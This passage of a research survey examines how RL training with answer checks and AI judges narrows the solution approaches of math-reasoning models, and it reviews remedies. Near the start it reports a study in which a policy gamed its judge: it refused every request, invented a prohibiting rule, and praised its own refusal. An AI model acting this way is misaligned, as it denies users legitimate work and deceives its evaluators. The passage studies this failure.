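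In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on judges' scores for general requests such as writing essays. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then trained three policies with GRPO on the smaller judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b assess the results.

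Policies trained with judges that did not reason earned rising scores from those judges, but their scores from the large model eventually fell. With judges that reasoned, both scores rose. The researchers found the reason when they read the outputs of one policy, a Llama model. In all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected, it refused the request, invented a rule that forbade the request, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. It also scored 89.6%, higher than several much stronger models, on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by a different model.

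Liu and colleagues did not measure diversity, but their policy answered every request with an invented prohibition, so it had clearly collapsed onto one strategy. The judges' errors caused this collapse, since the reward came only from the judges. A preference for conventional work cannot have been the reason, because an invented prohibition is not a conventional response to a request for an essay. Training on a judge moves a policy toward whatever the judge overrates, which may or may not be conventional work.

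The experiment also shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to its effect in training. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned had an agreement score of 89.3 with the large model. A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8, or 89.7 when it had a marking scheme for each request. The judge with the marking scheme had the highest score, but policies trained with it still learned to exploit it. A judge could also seem almost neutral between approaches on a fixed set of solutions and still push a policy strongly toward one of them.

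Part of the explanation may be the form of the reward. Liu and colleagues used the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, instead of the single score the judge would output. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 9 and 40% to 8, the reward is 8.6. If the probabilities for a second response are 59% and 41%, its reward is 8.59. The judge would output 9 for both responses, but their rewards still differ slightly, and GRPO can magnify that difference when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

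The closest case to mathematical derivations is QED-Nano, a small prover that Qu and colleagues trained. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which had itself been trained on a judge's scores. They then used reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, on about 5,000 olympiad problems. Gemini 3 Pro had written a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, used the schemes to grade 16 rollouts at a time.

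Training raised the model's average grade on ProofBench from 19.5% to 33.3% after imitation and 44.9% after reinforcement learning. An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of its proofs and described them as well structured and easy to follow. The main weakness the evaluator noted was a strong preference for heavy computation in geometry. Qu and colleagues write that they see this tendency in most language models and that it probably reflects the style of reasoning that current reinforcement learning favors.

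That explanation is plausible but untested, because they report no count of approaches before and after training. The preference could have come from the original Qwen model or from the DeepSeek proofs. It also fits poorly with the claim that judges favor the textbook method. Official solutions to olympiad geometry problems often avoid long calculations, and the marking schemes would tend to reward the official route. If the judge had strongly steered training toward that route, QED-Nano should have calculated less. A judge that rewards explicit, easily checked steps would push the model toward calculation, and so would training that refines whatever the model already does most.

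### How much of the narrowing belongs to judges

None of these experiments trains the same policy with and without a judge's view of the method and counts the approaches each version uses. This literature is growing quickly, so such a comparison may exist, but the available results give only indirect estimates.

In the nearest comparison, Lee and colleagues used a judge to widen the range of strategies, adding a reward for correct solutions whose approach was rare among the rollouts. An open Qwen judge sorted the rollouts by approach during training, and GPT-5.2, which had no part in training, counted the approaches afterwards. The researchers tried three versions of the reward on the smaller model.

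| Training | Approaches counted by GPT-5.2 | Approaches counted by the Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Answer check only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Answer check and judge's reward for variety | 1.43 to 1.50 | 1.66 to 1.79 |

By GPT-5.2's count, all three versions left fewer approaches than the answer check alone, even though the judge was supposed to reward variety. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge would classify as different. If so, adding a judge reduced the number of approaches by about 0.3, compared with the 0.5 lost to training on correct answers.

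That estimate is fragile. Another of their methods, which rewarded varied wording, also seemed to produce about 0.27 fewer approaches than the answer check. The difference shrank to 0.09 when they averaged over three seeds, and to 0.04 when Claude did the counting on the original run. The judge's apparent reduction in approaches could shrink in the same way. Rewarding variety also does more than change which methods the policy is encouraged to use. It gives different rewards to rollouts that are all correct, so the policy keeps training on problems it has already solved. And because this judge rewarded rarity, its effect is weak evidence of what a judge that rewards convention would do.

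The Olmo results put a rough upper limit on how much diversity is lost to a different kind of training, preference training on AI-judged pairs. Instruct lost 66 points of diversity in total, 23 of them in the stage that included these pairs. Even if the pairs caused that whole drop, they would account for about a third of the total loss. If preference training without them would have removed a tenth of the remaining diversity, as it did in Think, they would account for about a quarter. Both estimates are based on the text of final answers across many tasks, and the true share could be close to zero.

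The firmest measurements of narrowing in approaches to mathematical problems come from Lee and colleagues' runs with an answer check, in which no judge evaluated the method. Large losses of variety therefore occur without judges, and nobody has measured how much more variety would be lost with a judge that favors conventional methods. The extra loss would probably be largest late in training, when nearly all of the policy's solutions are correct.

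### The missing experiment

To measure how much of any narrowing comes from the judge, researchers would need to train the same starting model several times on the same problems, with different rewards. Each problem should have at least three approaches that the model can carry out. Every run should use the same correctness check and give a reward of 0 to any solution that fails it. The check has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer. Otherwise, a judge that penalizes a faulty argument behind a correct answer could look biased against the method.

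Comparing a run that uses only the answer check with a run that also uses a judge does not isolate the effect of the judge's preference between approaches, because the judge also introduces graded scores, random scoring error and updates when all the rollouts are correct. A third version of the reward can keep these three features and remove only the preference. The table shows invented rewards for four correct solutions to the cube problem.

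| Reward | Two casework solutions | Two nine-cube arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness check only | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Judge's scores | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.78, 0.82 |
| Judge's scores with the gap between approaches removed | 0.83, 0.87 | 0.83, 0.87 |

In the last row, a better write-up still scores higher, but neither approach has an advantage. The judge's view of the method therefore accounts for the difference in coverage between the runs with the second and third rewards. Comparing the third reward with the first would show how much narrowing comes from graded and noisy scores alone.

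The researchers should estimate the gap before training from the judge's scores on a large set of solutions matched for length and completeness, because a few rollouts would give too rough an estimate. The gap may change as the policy's writing changes, so they would need to remeasure it during training. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Removing the gap in the example reduces the standard deviation from 0.054 to 0.020, which would magnify the remaining differences. Dividing by the standard deviation of the judge's original scores in both runs avoids this.

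A model that supplied no rewards should sort the solutions by approach without knowing which run they came from, and people should check a sample, especially of the rare approaches. Coverage should be compared at equal accuracy as well as after equal numbers of steps, since a reward that raises accuracy faster would otherwise seem to narrow the range of approaches more. If coverage varies between seeds as much as it did for Lee and colleagues, the margin of error would be about 0.2 approaches with three runs per reward and about 0.1 with eight.

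The problems should include some where the judge prefers an approach that the policy seldom uses. If training only strengthens existing habits, that approach will become rarer. If the judge's preference matters, that approach should become more common than in the run with the gap removed, and it might even overtake the policy's usual method.

For judges that see a reference solution, another design takes less work and doesn't require estimating the gap. Researchers would write two equally good reference solutions for each problem, using different approaches, and randomly choose which one the judge sees. In a second training run, the judge would see the other reference for every problem. If each approach makes up a larger share of the policy's solutions when it appears in the reference, training has passed the judge's preference for the reference's approach on to the policy.

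## What narrowing costs in exploration and on new problems

A policy that has lost some approaches may still answer most questions well. The loss can hurt when someone samples many solutions hoping that one is right, when developers train the policy further and need varied solutions to reward, and when the policy's usual method cannot solve a problem. The evidence is best for repeated sampling, where researchers can hold the quality of the solutions fixed.

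### Many attempts at one problem

Lee and colleagues ran such a test on problems that can be solved in several ways. GPT-5.2 wrote a plan for each approach, and a weaker model attempted each problem repeatedly with each plan. They then drew sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that all followed one plan or were split evenly among two or four. They chose the plans at random, so each solution was equally likely to be correct in every kind of set, and only the number of approaches differed.

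Besides computing pass@k, they picked one answer from each set in two ways. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Best-of-N uses a process reward model to score each solution by its weakest step, then takes the answer from the highest-scoring solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 16 solutions per problem.

| Model | Method | One approach | Two approaches | Four approaches |
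|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Majority voting | 58.1 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Best-of-N | 67.0 | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Pass@16 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Majority voting | 45.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Best-of-N | 46.5 | 51.4 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pass@16 | 69.3 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Majority voting | 65.2 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Best-of-N | 72.6 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
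| GPT-4o-mini | Pass@16 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 89.2 |

Using more approaches raised the score in every row. Under majority voting, four solutions that each used a different approach did about as well as sixteen that all used the same one. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 66.0% with the four solutions and 65.2% with the sixteen.

The likely reason is that solutions by the same approach tend to fail together. Suppose one approach solves a problem 80% of the time and another 20%. Four attempts by one of them, picked at random, include a correct solution with an average probability of

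$$\frac{(1 - 0.2^4) + (1 - 0.8^4)}{2} \approx 0.79.$$

If one approach solves a problem 80% of the time and another 20%, two independent attempts by each produce at least one success with probability $1 - 0.2^2 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.97$. A single attempt is right half the time on average, whether the approaches are mixed evenly or one is picked at random. An even mix can never have a lower average pass@k than one approach picked at random, so only the size of the gain was in doubt. Majority voting has no such guarantee, so its gains are more informative.

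But training doesn't pick an approach at random. A policy that always used the 80% approach would succeed within four attempts 99.8% of the time, which beats the even mix. Variety is most useful when the best approach differs from problem to problem and the policy can't identify it in advance. The test therefore measures the value of variety at equal quality, and a trained policy may gain enough quality to make up for lost variety. This happened in Lee and colleagues' training runs. The share of OlympiadBench problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 60.3% to 64.4% for their smaller model and from 66.5% to 71.7% for the larger one, even though both used fewer approaches after training.

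The benefit also shrinks when a model has to think of the approaches itself. GPT-4o-mini gained 2.4 points from majority voting over 16 solutions when it used its own plans, compared with 6.4 points when GPT-5.2 supplied them. The best-of-N gain fell to 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

A model must also be able to carry out the alternatives. To test this, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B, one to answer with three different approaches and the other with three write-ups of the same approach. The two copies were about equally accurate when asked for a single solution. When they wrote three, the first was right 67.6% of the time on OlympiadBench and the second 55.5%. The gap was smaller for getting at least one of the three right (69.8% versus 65.8%), and on AIME problems the first copy was slightly behind.

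The accuracy gain was 11.7 points on problems whose alternative approaches the model could execute. On 30 problems whose alternatives only a stronger model could execute, it was 3.5 points, which could be chance. Losing an approach that a model can't execute therefore probably does little harm in repeated sampling. The risk may be greater on hard problems, because more of them can be solved in several ways. 49% of OlympiadBench problems passed the researchers' filter, compared with 33% of MATH problems.

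### The dispute over new ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the dispute its present form by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning based on answer checks. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them over tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

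Yue and colleagues concluded that training concentrates a model on correct solutions it could already produce. On AIME 2024, the problems that a trained model solved were nearly a subset of those its untrained version solved. The untrained model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Sampling more randomly from the trained model, until its token entropy matched the untrained model's, did not close the gap in problems solved. This suggests that training removed more than variety of wording.

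Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. When they counted a correct answer only if an AI judge also accepted its reasoning, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its untrained version at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Their theory explains how training that checks only answers can also improve reasoning. For example, if sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30%, and the model produces each half the time, the average reward is 0.6. Sound reasoning then receives 0.3 more than average and flawed reasoning 0.3 less.

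Lucky answers probably explain only part of the result. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest school word problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where code rarely passes every test by luck. The stricter measure also relies on an AI judge. If that judge rejected valid but unusual reasoning, the measure would leave out the rare solutions that give an untrained model its advantage.

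*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) reanalyzed the statistics and found many of the published reversals less certain than they looked. Of nine released models tested at the usual limits on solution length, only one met the criterion for a real reversal. It did so narrowly, and failed after a correction for multiple tests. The length limits also distort the comparison. At 8,000 tokens, one untrained model hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, and its trained version in 12%.

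Chen Yang then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with one model's training set. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters led by 7.6 and 11.4 points with one attempt but trailed by about 2 points with 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. Some of the other tests were too weak to show whether there was a loss. One had only about a 20% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

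In the reanalysis, an untrained model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The trained model's losses at large numbers of attempts came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems that, like the second one, it stopped solving. On these, it kept reaching the same wrong answer, often the untrained model's most common mistake. Even when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue, it solved fewer than half of them.

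*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a likely explanation, similar to the selection bias that Gai and colleagues describe. Rare correct solutions often don't appear in a small group of rollouts, so training can settle on other solutions before rewarding a correct one. A policy stuck on one wrong answer has narrowed harmfully, but Chen Yang compared answers and did not sort the solutions by approach.

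Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) gives more evidence that training concentrates existing ability. It compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to a trained model's score, after subtracting losses of the same kind. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, 3.5% held up when the models tried again or someone read the solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them when given up to 64 attempts.

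Concentration can still produce solutions that a model almost never wrote before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length. If each of 20 steps succeeds 70% of the time, only 0.08% of attempts succeed, but at 90% per step, 12% do. Researchers could describe this change as greater reliability on each step or as a new ability to solve the whole problem. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) makes a related argument about skills that a model has separately but has not yet combined.

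Solutions from a teacher model can add more. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model supply solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve, then applied ordinary GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the untrained level, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

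By 2026, most of the evidence supported a middle position. According to Pan and colleagues, training mostly sharpens what the model can already do on familiar tasks and may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence. Training does lower some models' scores when they are allowed many attempts, but the loss was about 2 points in the best-controlled comparison. These losses arose from training on answer checks, so they can occur without an AI judge.

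### What later training can select from

If a policy has only one approach, later training has few alternatives to reinforce. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve* using arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model could not rely on what it already knew.

Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. Others gave the operations and the result and asked for the starting number. A solver can work forward through the operations, using an unknown for the starting number if it isn't given, or undo them from the end. It is natural to work from whichever number is given.

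The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on forward solutions, backward solutions or an even mix. All three versions then solved about 80% of short problems. Reinforcement learning on longer problems separated them:

| Approaches in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forward only | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 50% |
| Both | at least 95% |

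The mixed version chose between approaches at random before reinforcement learning, which taught it which one to use for each kind of problem. The two single-approach models improved on problems that suited their approach and hardly at all on the rest. No new approach emerged during training. This is good evidence that a narrow starting policy limits what later training can achieve. However, the single-approach models had never learned the alternative in fine-tuning, which is different from learning it and then losing it.

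Approach coverage is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it can fall on each problem without the model losing an approach altogether. Before reinforcement learning, the mixed model solved the same problem sometimes forward and sometimes backward. Afterward, it used mostly one approach per problem, so its coverage on each problem would have fallen toward 1, even though it kept both approaches and used them better. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the solutions were forward, again with nearly perfect accuracy. A test of whether a policy has lost an approach would use problems that only the now-rare approach can solve.

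### Problems that need another method

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue that a single template for reasoning will inevitably fail under new conditions. This is plausible, but they assume it in their theory and do not establish it in their experiments.

*OMEGA* (2025) comes closer to a test. It trains models on families of mathematical problems and then tests them on problems that require a new strategy. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the familiar kinds, by nearly 70 percentage points for one kind of polygon problem, but in most settings accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. Because it was already near zero before training, these results show that the models failed to gain a strategy, not that they lost one. Only one setting, a set of problems about the rank of a matrix, showed the kind of harm we would expect from narrowing. The untrained model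 did unusually well on these problems and lost that success after training.

Programming results show a similar limit. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small Qwen model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Training raised its success rate from nearly zero to 60% to 70% on problems that combined skills in ways it had not practiced, such as a moving box with gravity. It still solved almost no problems that involved a different kind of motion, such as a path that repeats perfectly.

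### Discoveries and failures in research

If narrowing seriously handicaps models, the handicap should show on unsolved problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, AI had also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one set of polynomials can reverse the effect of another. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that month that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

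These results rule out the strongest form of the worry, since any narrowing these models had undergone did not stop them from finding results that had eluded mathematicians for decades. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of training. Developers have published few details, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI judges scored the reasoning or how many attempts failed. An approach that a policy uses once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts, so a narrow policy can still make a discovery if its developers can run enough attempts. A new result may also come from taking a standard method further than before.

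Elliptic curves are one such case. *Quanta Magazine* reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had broken the record for a curve's rank, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, but with a technique from 2006. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The models could have failed because they had too few approaches, but also because they chose experiments poorly or had too little time. Showing that narrowing was the cause would require comparing them with a similar model that had kept more approaches.

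A broader study suggests that AI agents can have more trouble making unusual ideas work than coming up with them. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave agents ten machine-learning competitions and compared their solutions with hundreds or thousands of public human solutions for each. The agents' solutions were more novel than those of medal-winning humans but performed worse. The novelty comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the medal winners had already seen what worked for others. GPT-5 rated the novelty, and Bhushan and colleagues had checked its ratings against human ones only on a different question: whether an agent's solution differed from its own earlier attempts.

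### What convergence buys

Most people who ask a model a question read one answer, so a policy that always uses its most reliable approach serves them better than one that varies its approach for no reason. Part of the measured benefit of reinforcement learning is greater reliability of this general kind. Shan Yang found that training raised single-attempt accuracy by about 8 points through reliability alone on recent contest problems that the original models nearly always had room to finish. That figure combines any gain from choosing better approaches with any gain from making fewer mistakes within them.

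Convergence may also make solutions easier to check. A marking scheme for the usual method applies directly, and a reader who has seen many casework solutions knows to look for a missing case. The grant reviewers that Boudreau and colleagues studied were harsher on proposals close to their own research, which may have been because they knew where to look for flaws. AI checkers may not benefit in the same way, since the verifiers that Lu and colleagues studied accepted more wrong solutions when those solutions resembled their own. The advantage is more plausible when a human expert checks the work than when the judge is a model similar to the policy.

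Keeping a rare approach may reduce single-attempt accuracy only slightly. Suppose a standard method works 80% of the time on 90% of problems and never on the rest, while another approach works half the time on every problem. A policy that always uses the standard method solves 72% of problems on one attempt and 90% within 64 attempts. A policy that uses the other approach in 5% of its attempts solves 71% on one attempt and 98% within 64. A developer who measures only single-attempt accuracy or a user who wants one quick answer would choose the first policy. Someone who has a problem the standard method can't solve, and who can recognize a correct solution, would be much better off with the second.

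## Ways to keep unusual correct solutions in training

A developer who wants to keep a rare approach can change how the grader scores it, how the training method uses the score, or how the model samples solutions. Changing the grader can remove a judge's bias, but it can't stop the narrowing that happens when the reward depends only on the answer. Changing how training uses the score, or how the model samples, could in principle counter both.

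### Fairer marking

A single reference solution can limit a judge to one method, so an obvious remedy is to supply several. The grader built by Mahdavi and colleagues marks each solution against the closest of many write-ups from a forum. It analyzes the references and writes the marking schemes once per problem, so each solution needs only two model calls. This would keep the computation manageable in training. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest using the grader to supply rewards, but they did not train a policy with it.

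In one version, solutions earn points for proving milestones, which are intermediate statements on the way to the answer. Any proof of a milestone counts, but a solution that uses a different method may not prove the same milestones. On the cube problem, the milestones of the casework solution would be the counts for the three colors, 280, 420 and 560. The nine-cube argument proves none of them, so it would need its own reference.

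An easier remedy is to tell the judge that the marking scheme describes one sufficient solution, not a required one. The ProofBench grader's prompt, reprinted by Qu and colleagues, describes the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script" and ranks mathematical validity above it. When a proof uses another valid method, the judge must match each step to the checkpoint with the same logical role, and must not deduct points for omitting a step that the method doesn't need. A strict version of the prompt keeps the matching rule but tells the judge to penalize any omitted step.

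One of QED-Nano's marking schemes shows how much this can matter. The problem is to count the pairs of grid paths that never meet, where one path runs from (0,0) to (4,4), the other runs from (2,0) to (6,4), and each step goes one unit up or right. The scheme starts from all $70^2 = 4{,}900$ pairs and subtracts those that meet. Swapping the rest of the two paths after their first meeting point turns the pairs that meet into pairs with exchanged destinations. There are $210 \times 15 = 3{,}150$ of these, which leaves 1,750 pairs that never meet.

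A solver could instead advance both paths one diagonal at a time, tabulating the number of ways to reach each pair of positions without the paths meeting. This also gives 1,750, but it never counts all the pairs or the pairs that meet. A judge that read the scheme literally would award one point out of seven, for the final answer. Under the open prompt, it could award all seven, provided it could work out which parts of the table replace the swapping argument.

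Qu and colleagues compared five grading prompts on 438 human-graded proofs of 22 problems. They measured each score relative to the grader's average for the same problem, because overscoring every solution equally does no harm in GRPO. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the strict prompt had the lowest average error of the five, 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for the open prompt. In the earlier ProofBench results, by contrast, strict instructions made three other judges rank proofs less accurately.

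The strict prompt may have done well because it stopped a small grader from giving unearned credit, and because few of the proofs used a method the scheme had not anticipated. Qu and colleagues also used this prompt when they chose the grader for training. A developer who selects a prompt by its overall error can therefore penalize valid alternatives without seeing a test that would reveal the problem.

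Their better reason for leaving out the reference solution was that adding it raised GPT-OSS-20B's error from 1.19 to 1.26 points on problems from their training set, measured against Gemini 3 Pro's grades. Leaving it out removes one source of anchoring and does not appear to make grading less accurate, although the marking scheme still describes a route. Some of their schemes describe two routes. For example, one geometry scheme offers seven points for either an argument from a known theorem or working out the angles directly. A solver who used coordinates would still depend on the judge to find equivalent steps.

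### Bonuses for unusual insight

Some marking schemes offer extra credit for unusual ideas. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write schemes for about 16,000 math problems, based on its own correct and incorrect solutions. Each scheme lists suggested steps from the standard solution path. It may also list pitfalls that lose credit and bonuses for clever or alternative reasoning. During training, a judge decides which items a solution satisfies and at which step. The model being trained then gets a separate adjustment for each step, on top of the usual reward for a correct answer.

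Xie and colleagues print two example schemes, and in both the bonus rewards a version of the standard method. In one problem, $x + \frac1y = 3$ and $y + \frac1x = 4$, and the task is to find $xy + \frac{1}{xy}$. The suggested steps are to multiply the equations, expand the product to $xy + 2 + \frac{1}{xy} = 12$, and subtract 2. The bonus is for doing this without solving for $x$ or $y$.

A solver who solves for $y$ gets $3y^2 - 12y + 4 = 0$, and then $xy = 3y - 1 = 5 \pm 2\sqrt6$. The reciprocal is $5 \mp 2\sqrt6$, so the sum is again 10. This solution is valid, but it earns neither credit for the suggested steps nor the bonus.

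Suppose all eight rollouts reach 10, six by multiplying the equations and two by solving for $y$ directly. The answer check gives them all an advantage of zero, so only the marking scheme affects the update. Xie and colleagues compare rollouts one step at a time and divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Whether the two direct solutions are penalized, though valid, then depends on how the judge fills in one field. If the judge records the missing multiplication as a failure at step 1, that step gets an advantage of −1.73 in the direct solutions and +0.58 in the other six. If the judge decides that the item doesn't apply to any step of the direct solutions, they stay out of the comparison and receive no penalty.

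Bonuses are also uncommon, making up about a tenth of the items that Xie and colleagues checked, or fewer than one per problem. Correct solutions earned only 12.5% of the bonuses available to them. The bonus score rose during training, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the model discovering alternative strategies. But they did not count the approaches it used, and their two examples suggest that a model can earn bonuses while still using the standard method. They acknowledge that the schemes may favor GPT-5's preferred reasoning and neglect strategies it seldom used.

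A grading scheme that lists only pitfalls may allow more varied solutions, because it gives no credit for following the standard path. In tests on six benchmarks, its accuracy averaged 71.97%, compared with 71.39% for suggested steps alone and 72.53% for the full scheme. If further tests also show such small differences, developers could drop the suggested steps and lose little accuracy.

None of these studies reports separate results for unusual correct solutions, so their overall gains don't show that the remedies make grading fairer to those solutions.

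### Giving rare approaches more weight

Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, leaves the correctness check alone and changes how much each rollout counts. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, a checker scores them, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages. A larger model, usually from the same family as the policy, then reads all eight and groups them by their main idea. If $z_i$ is the ordinary advantage of rollout $i$ and $f_i$ is the number of rollouts in its group, the new advantage is

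$$A_i = \frac{z_i}{f_i^{\alpha}}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the method is ordinary GRPO, and at 1 a rollout that shares its approach with six others counts one-seventh as much as a rollout with a unique approach.

Suppose a policy attempts the cube problem eight times. Five casework solutions and one nine-cube argument are correct, and two casework solutions are wrong. The advantages are:

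| Rollouts | Group size | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct, casework | 7 | +0.58 | +0.22 | +0.08 |
| 1 correct, nine-cube argument | 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong, casework | 7 | −1.73 | −0.65 | −0.25 |

The correct nine-cube argument keeps its full advantage, while the advantages of the other solutions shrink. Rare failures also keep their full weight, so a lone wrong attempt at a new method would get an advantage of −1.73, seven times the penalty for a wrong casework solution at $\alpha = 1$.

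At $\alpha = 1$, the advantages within a group add up to that group's average advantage, so an approach no longer gains from being common. For that sum to be positive, the approach must still succeed more often than the average across all rollouts. Suppose casework is right in five of six attempts and the nine-cube argument in one of two. The nine-cube advantages then add up to −0.58, compared with −1.15 under ordinary GRPO. The method therefore slows the loss of an approach that the policy does not yet carry out reliably, but does not reverse it.

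If all eight solutions are correct, every ordinary advantage is zero, so the weights have no effect. This avoids further training on problems the policy has already solved, which Chen and colleagues consider the most harmful kind of training for diversity, but it also prevents the method from restoring a rare approach on those problems.

The weights also cannot correct a biased judge. Suppose a judge gives six correct casework solutions 0.9 and two correct nine-cube arguments 0.8. At $\alpha = 1$, each casework solution gets about +0.10 and each nine-cube argument −0.87. The weights raise the penalty on each rare solution from three to nine times the gain for each common one. The method depends on a reward that gives correct unusual solutions full marks, as an answer check does.

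### What the weighting achieved

Hu and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They summarized pass@k with AUC@K, which is roughly the average of pass@k over 1 to $K$ attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Uniqueness weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | AUC@64 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| AIME | AUC@256 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
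| Humanity's Last Exam, math | AUC@64 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, math | AUC@256 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Olympiad physics | AUC@64 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |

Ordinary training lowered the AIME score below its starting point, and the weighting raised it. On the math part of Humanity's Last Exam, with up to 64 attempts the weighted model was ahead, but with up to 256 it only matched the untrained model. For Qwen3-8B, AUC@64 on that exam was 0.190 with ordinary GRPO and 0.217 with the weighting, a gain about as large as for Qwen2.5-7B. For OLMo-3-7B, the scores were 0.155 and 0.159, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

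These scores measure how many problems the model solves, and a model can solve more problems without using more approaches. To measure approaches directly, Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, grouped those that used the same approach, and counted how many of these approaches appeared among a model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more approaches than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other sixteen. On the tangent problem, it found all five human approaches, including the argument from similar triangles, while the untrained model found two. On the grid-coloring problem, it found three of four, while the untrained model found one.

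Four wins and no losses would happen one time in sixteen if each model were equally likely to win. The measure also favors the more accurate model. In 32 attempts, a model that is right 10% of the time produces about three correct solutions, so it is unlikely to show five methods, while one that is right half the time produces about sixteen. Approach coverage avoids this bias by fixing the number of correct solutions. The comparison leaves out the model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding rarity.

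The weighting might help for a reason unrelated to rare approaches. If all eight rollouts use the same method, every advantage falls to one-eighth of its original value at $\alpha = 1$, so training puts less emphasis on such problems. Researchers could test this by shuffling the group labels among the rollouts for each problem. If the gains remained, recognizing rare approaches would not have produced them.

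### When the policy learns to satisfy the judge

Lee and colleagues tested a similar reward for variety, but training with it left fewer approaches than ordinary GRPO did. The reward adds a bonus to each correct solution based on $n$, the number of correct rollouts the Qwen judge puts in its group. One version of the bonus was $1/n$, so the bonuses for a problem add up to the number of approaches, however unevenly the policy uses them. Another was $1/\sqrt n$, which also rewards balance. Seven solutions by one approach and one by another receive a total of 3.65, while an even split of the eight receives 4. A third version smoothed the square root to allow for the small number of rollouts.

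The table gives approach coverage for Qwen2.5-3B, the only model they trained this way. Pass@32 is the percentage of OlympiadBench problems that the model solved within 32 attempts.

| Training | Coverage, GPT-5.2 | Coverage, Qwen judge | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 1.79 | 1.70 | 64.4 |
| With $1/\sqrt n$ | 1.43 | 1.66 | 65.0 |
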